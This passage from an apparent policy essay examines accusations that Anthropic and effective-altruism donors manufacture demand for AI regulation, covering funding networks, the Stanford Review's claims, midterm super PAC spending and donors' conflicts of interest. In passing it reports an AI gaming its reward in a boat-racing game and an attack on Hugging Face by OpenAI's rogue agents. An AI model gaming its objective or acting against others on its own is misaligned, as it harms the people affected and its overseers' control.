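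a16z has consistently opposed rules on the development of models. That position suits a firm whose start-ups would rather avoid them, just as supporting SB 53 suited a company that already published a safety policy. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which also invests in AI companies. Gizmodo reports that while he was advising the White House, the firm put $22 million into Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. He and Craft say they sold much of their stake in the industry. None of this shows that Sacks or a16z is wrong about a particular rule, and Anthropic deserves the same treatment.

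### Motive and merit

A sincere company and a cynical one would often behave alike. Either might warn that AI is dangerous, ask for rules that bind its competitors, and accept some expense to look responsible. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) found that Anthropic's reputation for safety was helping it win large business customers, so even expensive precautions can be profitable.

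In September 2026, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic has since postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and says it may wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready.

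By Sacks's test, the delay counts in the company's favour, though it lasted only six weeks and smaller experiments continued. But the test was unfair, because a company that believed its own warnings might still refuse to slow down alone. In the same post, Sacks called trading some power for reliability "simply good business", so by his own account slowing down wouldn't prove sincerity either.

The company's history is somewhat better evidence. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, published an account of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The system scored points by driving in circles and setting the boat on fire instead of finishing the race. Amodei thought this explained the safety problem. He and Clark were worrying about AI systems with badly chosen goals more than four years before they helped found Anthropic. Amodei also asked the Senate for a testing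 and auditing regime in 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger that expensive rules could easily have hurt.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, and its October draft protected it from the government. People can also exaggerate a danger they sincerely believe in. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said that some of the company's claims "can be verified now", while others would depend on the future. The warning about hacking has held up well, since officials in an administration hostile to Anthropic came to share it. His prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years remains unproven.

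A company can also back a good rule for selfish reasons. Malone News compares Anthropic to the big Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. In 1906 Congress extended inspection to their smaller competitors, and the big packers got taxpayers to pay for it. The newsletter treats this as a plain case of regulatory capture, but Americans also got safer meat. Congress could have kept the inspections and charged the packers for them. Likewise, it could adopt the outside evaluations that Anthropic proposes, license the evaluators, and reject the October draft's limits on when the government may stop a model.

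## The charge that philanthropic money manufactures demand for regulation

A charge of regulatory capture at least makes sense against Anthropic, which has a product to sell. Critics on the tech right also make a second charge, against people who mostly have no such product. They say that a few rich donors linked to effective altruism pay for the research that finds AI dangerous, the groups that lobby about it, the fellows who advise Congress and the evaluators who test the models. As a result, they argue, legislators hear the same warning from many people and groups and mistake it for a consensus.

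The critics are mostly right about who funds the groups advocating AI regulation. They have a much weaker case for inferring that the donors decide what these groups say, or that the public would not want regulation without this funding.

### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities, as Forlini explains. Bed nets that protect children from malaria were an early favourite because they are cheap and researchers can measure how many lives they save.

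Some members then took up longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Counting future people can make AI safety look like a better use of money than nets. If nets save one life for about $5,000, a million dollars saves 200 people. Suppose the same million, spent on AI safety, lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. That saves an average of eight of the 8 billion people now alive, far fewer than the nets save. But if 100 trillion people could live in the future, it saves an average of 100,000 of them.

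Glasspool Malone and Malone, who write the newsletter Malone News, compare this reasoning to Dick Cheney's "One Percent Doctrine", under which the government would treat a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty. They have a point, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change, and a large enough imagined future can justify almost any expense. But the case for AI safety doesn't depend on this reasoning, since even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

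AI hasn't taken over the effective altruism movement's budget either. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. His organisation supports the movement but doesn't direct it, and the movement has no leader.

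### From congressional fellows to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some objections came from researchers on AI bias, who thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms already happening. That December Politico reported on a similar arrangement in which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society.

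These salaries are worth worrying about. A senator with no technical staff may let the fellow choose which experts to meet, and the fellow may hope for a later job in the field the donor funds. Congressional offices should disclose who pays their fellows, whether it's a foundation or Google. But three years later Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, so the fellows have at most influenced what members discuss and propose.

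In January 2025, Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* described well-funded movements lobbying for regulation while their members took key posts in the American and British governments. Trump's officials took up the theme in September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay on pacing. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", while Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported that Sacks had also suggested the companies' calls for regulation might be "an election-season psyop". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective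 altruists as the enemy.

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo was circulating in the White House the following week. Its writer, a Trump political adviser who works outside the White House, claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among its builders. Both Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but Anthropic has close ties to it. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 of the company's employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined.

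The Malones make a more careful argument than the officials. In their account, donors pay for researchers who define a threat, then for evaluators, fellowships, policy groups and journalists. People who sincerely agree end up training, hiring and citing one another, until a philosophical argument looks like an independent scientific consensus. "None of this requires a conspiracy," they write. Coefficient Giving is open about building a field. Through *Project Tailwind*, it invites people to found new AI safety initiatives and take on problems "that no one owns".

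### The Stanford Review's investigation

In the autumn of 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. It claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the two companies disclosed in July, and ends with Amodei's essay on 12 September.

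| Event in 2026 | Link that the Review reports | Problem with the inference |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduce AI bills | Both had taken donations from Anthropic | Obernolte had published a draft on 4 June, before the attack |
| 28 July: AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Two nonprofits with ties to effective altruism helped organise it | Some 1,300 employees of competing companies chose to sign |
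| 26 August: METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, publish their investigation of the attack | Their founders and investigators had worked for, or taken money from, groups in the movement | OpenAI had brought both groups in and had already disclosed the attack itself |
| September: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before he posted | Shows planned publicity, but no payment or instruction from a donor |

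The Coxon episode is the Review's best evidence. Coxon's account on X was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Encode's general counsel, reposted his thread within 15 minutes. Somebody had clearly told a newspaper and probably some allies beforehand. People who resign in protest often do that, and it doesn't affect whether Coxon's warning was true.

Other links are weak. One organiser of the employees' letter had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress, so the job is poor evidence of a plot to slow it. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded the institute but doesn't run it.

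In a field this small, connections are almost unavoidable. Suppose that seven in ten AI safety groups take money from the same funder, and that three groups picked at random respond to a crisis without consulting anyone. The chance that at least one of them takes the funder's money is 97 percent, and the chance that all three do is 34 percent. The Review also counts old jobs, forum accounts, marriages and former flatmates, so it would have found a network even if no one had planned anything. A reader could use the same method to connect the Review's article to David Sacks, who wrote for the paper as a student, and to the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded it, but those connections wouldn't show that either man had anything to do with the article.

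### Where the safety money comes from

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By late 2023, its public database listed roughly $300 million in grants for reducing risks from AI. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple had given more than $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, including over $600 million in the latest fiscal year. The largest share went to global health.

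A single grant can still dominate a small organisation's funding. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it Tallinn's, and asks outside "recommenders" to judge applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in two of its rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising group. Recommenders with so little time can hardly dictate anyone's findings, but they probably favour people whose reputation they already know, which can keep a field narrow.

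The Future of Life Institute has a different main benefactor, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to Politico, he gave the institute tokens worth more than $600 million in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about ten years ago. The three funders share many beliefs, and Tallinn has been active in two of the three, but their money comes from separate fortunes.

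METR is the hardest case to check. The Malones report that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million of new commitments over six months without naming the source of most of the money. They are right to object, because METR is a leading candidate to supply the evaluators who work inside AI companies, and the public should know who funds it and whether those donors own shares in the companies it tests. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* goes further, treating the evaluators as members of a like-minded clique that wants to control AI. To show that donors had bought METR's results, critics would need to find errors in its tests.

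### The other side's money

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, had raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two groups' election spending, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, give the totals for the best-known industry donors:

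| Who spent | Amount | When | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 2026 midterms | Candidates who favour stricter AI rules |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 2026 midterms | Candidates who favour lighter ones |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | 2025–26 election cycle | Mainly Republicans |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | $50 million | 2025–26 election cycle | Mainly Republicans |
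| Anthropic | $40 million committed | 2026 | Public First's nonprofit arm |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added up. Andreessen and Horowitz donated to Leading the Future. The Brockmans' total apparently includes a $25 million gift to Leading the Future and another $25 million that Greg Brockman gave to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee, in September 2025. Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest* (2026) called the MAGA Inc. gift the largest the committee received in the second half of 2025.

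The figure for Anthropic comes from the Malones. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that the company barred Public First's nonprofit from using its money on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. The restriction is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's other expenses and free up other funds for elections. Anthropic has a stake in the rules, so the suspicion of capture fits its corporate donations better than it fits a foundation's research grants.

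Leading the Future has been less open about some of its spending. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. If METR should name its donors, Leading the Future should be open about this spending too.

The industry also spends money on ordinary lobbying. Meta alone reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects, and OpenAI reported a little under $2 million. The free-market think tanks also share donors. Charles Koch, the industrialist, co-founded the Cato Institute, and he and his brother David founded Americans for Prosperity. Writers at both have opposed licences for AI. A hostile researcher could trace Koch's money and call their agreement manufactured, but that would not answer Juan Londoño's arguments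 about secret vetting.

Spending didn't reliably win elections for either side. Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost a House primary in Manhattan after Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Across the midterms, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of its races still uncalled. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence that its policies are popular.

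### What shared funding does to a field

The groups the donors fund disagree a great deal about policy, which suggests that the donors are not buying a single message. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence. Encode, which the institute funds, praised the FRONTIER Act, which contains no such prohibition. Open Philanthropy paid for Carpenter and Ezell's sceptical study of an FDA for AI. In 2025 it also set up a fund of at least $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress, causes the tech right supports.

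The Center for AI Policy, which wrote the strictest licensing bill, appealed publicly for donations in 2025 because it was running out of money. A network of billionaires determined to get licences could easily have funded it.

Safety advocates also argued about whether to seek public support. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described hesitation in the movement's more technocratic wing about talking to Tucker Carlson or Bernie Sanders. Some thought a mass movement might do more harm than good.

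But these disagreements are mostly about remedies. Nearly all the funded groups believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, partly because donors who believe this tend to fund groups that agree. A researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible might struggle to get another grant. Agreement among 20 such groups is therefore weaker evidence of danger than agreement among 20 groups with unrelated funders. A sceptic should give more weight to people outside the network, including the Trump officials who became alarmed about hacking in 2026.

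### Whether the public's demand is real

Americans were already uneasy about AI when the critics first complained about fellows in Congress. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023. ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter both appeared during that period, so Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the campaign.

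Later polls show that campaigning can make people care more about AI. In a post that Zvi reprints, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that autumn, when Coxon and Hugging Face were in the news, as in the whole previous year. This partly supports the critics, since Coxon's allies had helped to spread his warning. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Shor also found that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though the word "could" makes that easy to accept, and that 80 percent thought widespread job losses likely.

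Much of the hostility to AI came from outside the safety movement. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Sun said that this populist anger was already growing when it "collided" with warnings about rogue AI agents. She added that people on the left had long distrusted the safety advocates as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe. The advocates also seem to have little ability to mobilise the public themselves. When some of them protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, the crowd numbered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

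The industry was no more successful at manufacturing enthusiasm for AI. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash in October, but it mostly stayed out of close races. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Forlini noted that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began attacking effective altruism.

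Donors have much more influence over what legislators propose than over whether the public wants regulation. Few voters have an opinion on deadlines for reporting accidents, but groups like Encode do, and they can give a sympathetic legislator a finished clause. Philanthropy has helped turn a vague public wish for regulation into bills about catastrophic risk, when voters might have preferred bills about jobs or electricity prices. Critics can fairly complain about that, but they are wrong to claim that the wish itself is fake.

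### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Capture requires a regulated business that gains from the rules. Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook and from Asana, which sells project-management software. Licences for frontier models would bring Asana no customers, and strict rules on open models could hurt Meta, Facebook's parent. In Yandle's terms he is a Baptist, someone who supports regulation out of conviction. A sincere billionaire can still push a country into bad laws, but that is an objection to the power of money in politics, and it applies equally to Andreessen.

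But Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI. The transfer removes their personal profit, but their causes still gain when the shares rise. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives a direct example, since the value of Coefficient's AI investments will partly determine how many malaria nets the charity can buy.

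Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, so the couple's stake may now be worth $2 billion if they have kept it. If a pause then cut the company's value by 10 percent, their causes would lose $200 million, a third of what the couple gave away in fiscal 2025. Their causes would gain the same amount if a rule that hurt only Anthropic's rivals raised Anthropic's value by 10 percent. The stake therefore gives the couple a reason to oppose the most drastic safety proposals and a reason to favour the kind of rule that Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting, but nobody has shown that they acted on either.

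The Redwood grant creates a more specific conflict of interest, because the donors behind Redwood's main funder had a stake in OpenAI's closest rival when Redwood investigated OpenAI's rogue agents. OpenAI invited Redwood in regardless, and the conflict doesn't make the findings wrong, but Redwood should disclose it in anything it publishes about either company. Transformer sets a reasonable example in its article on the wealth of Anthropic's employees by disclosing that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

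Such conflicts will become more common. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer cites an estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each pledge would be worth over $21 billion, and all seven together about $150 billion. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only part of that will go to AI safety, but even a small part would exceed everything the field has received so far.

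Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, worries about how much safety funders stand to lose if AI companies' valuations collapse. Relying on AI shares is also a danger if the valuations hold up, because an evaluator who finds a serious flaw in Claude could reduce the value of the shares that fund her salary. Funders could weaken that link by selling their AI shares, fixing grants in dollars several years ahead and publishing their holdings alongside their grants.
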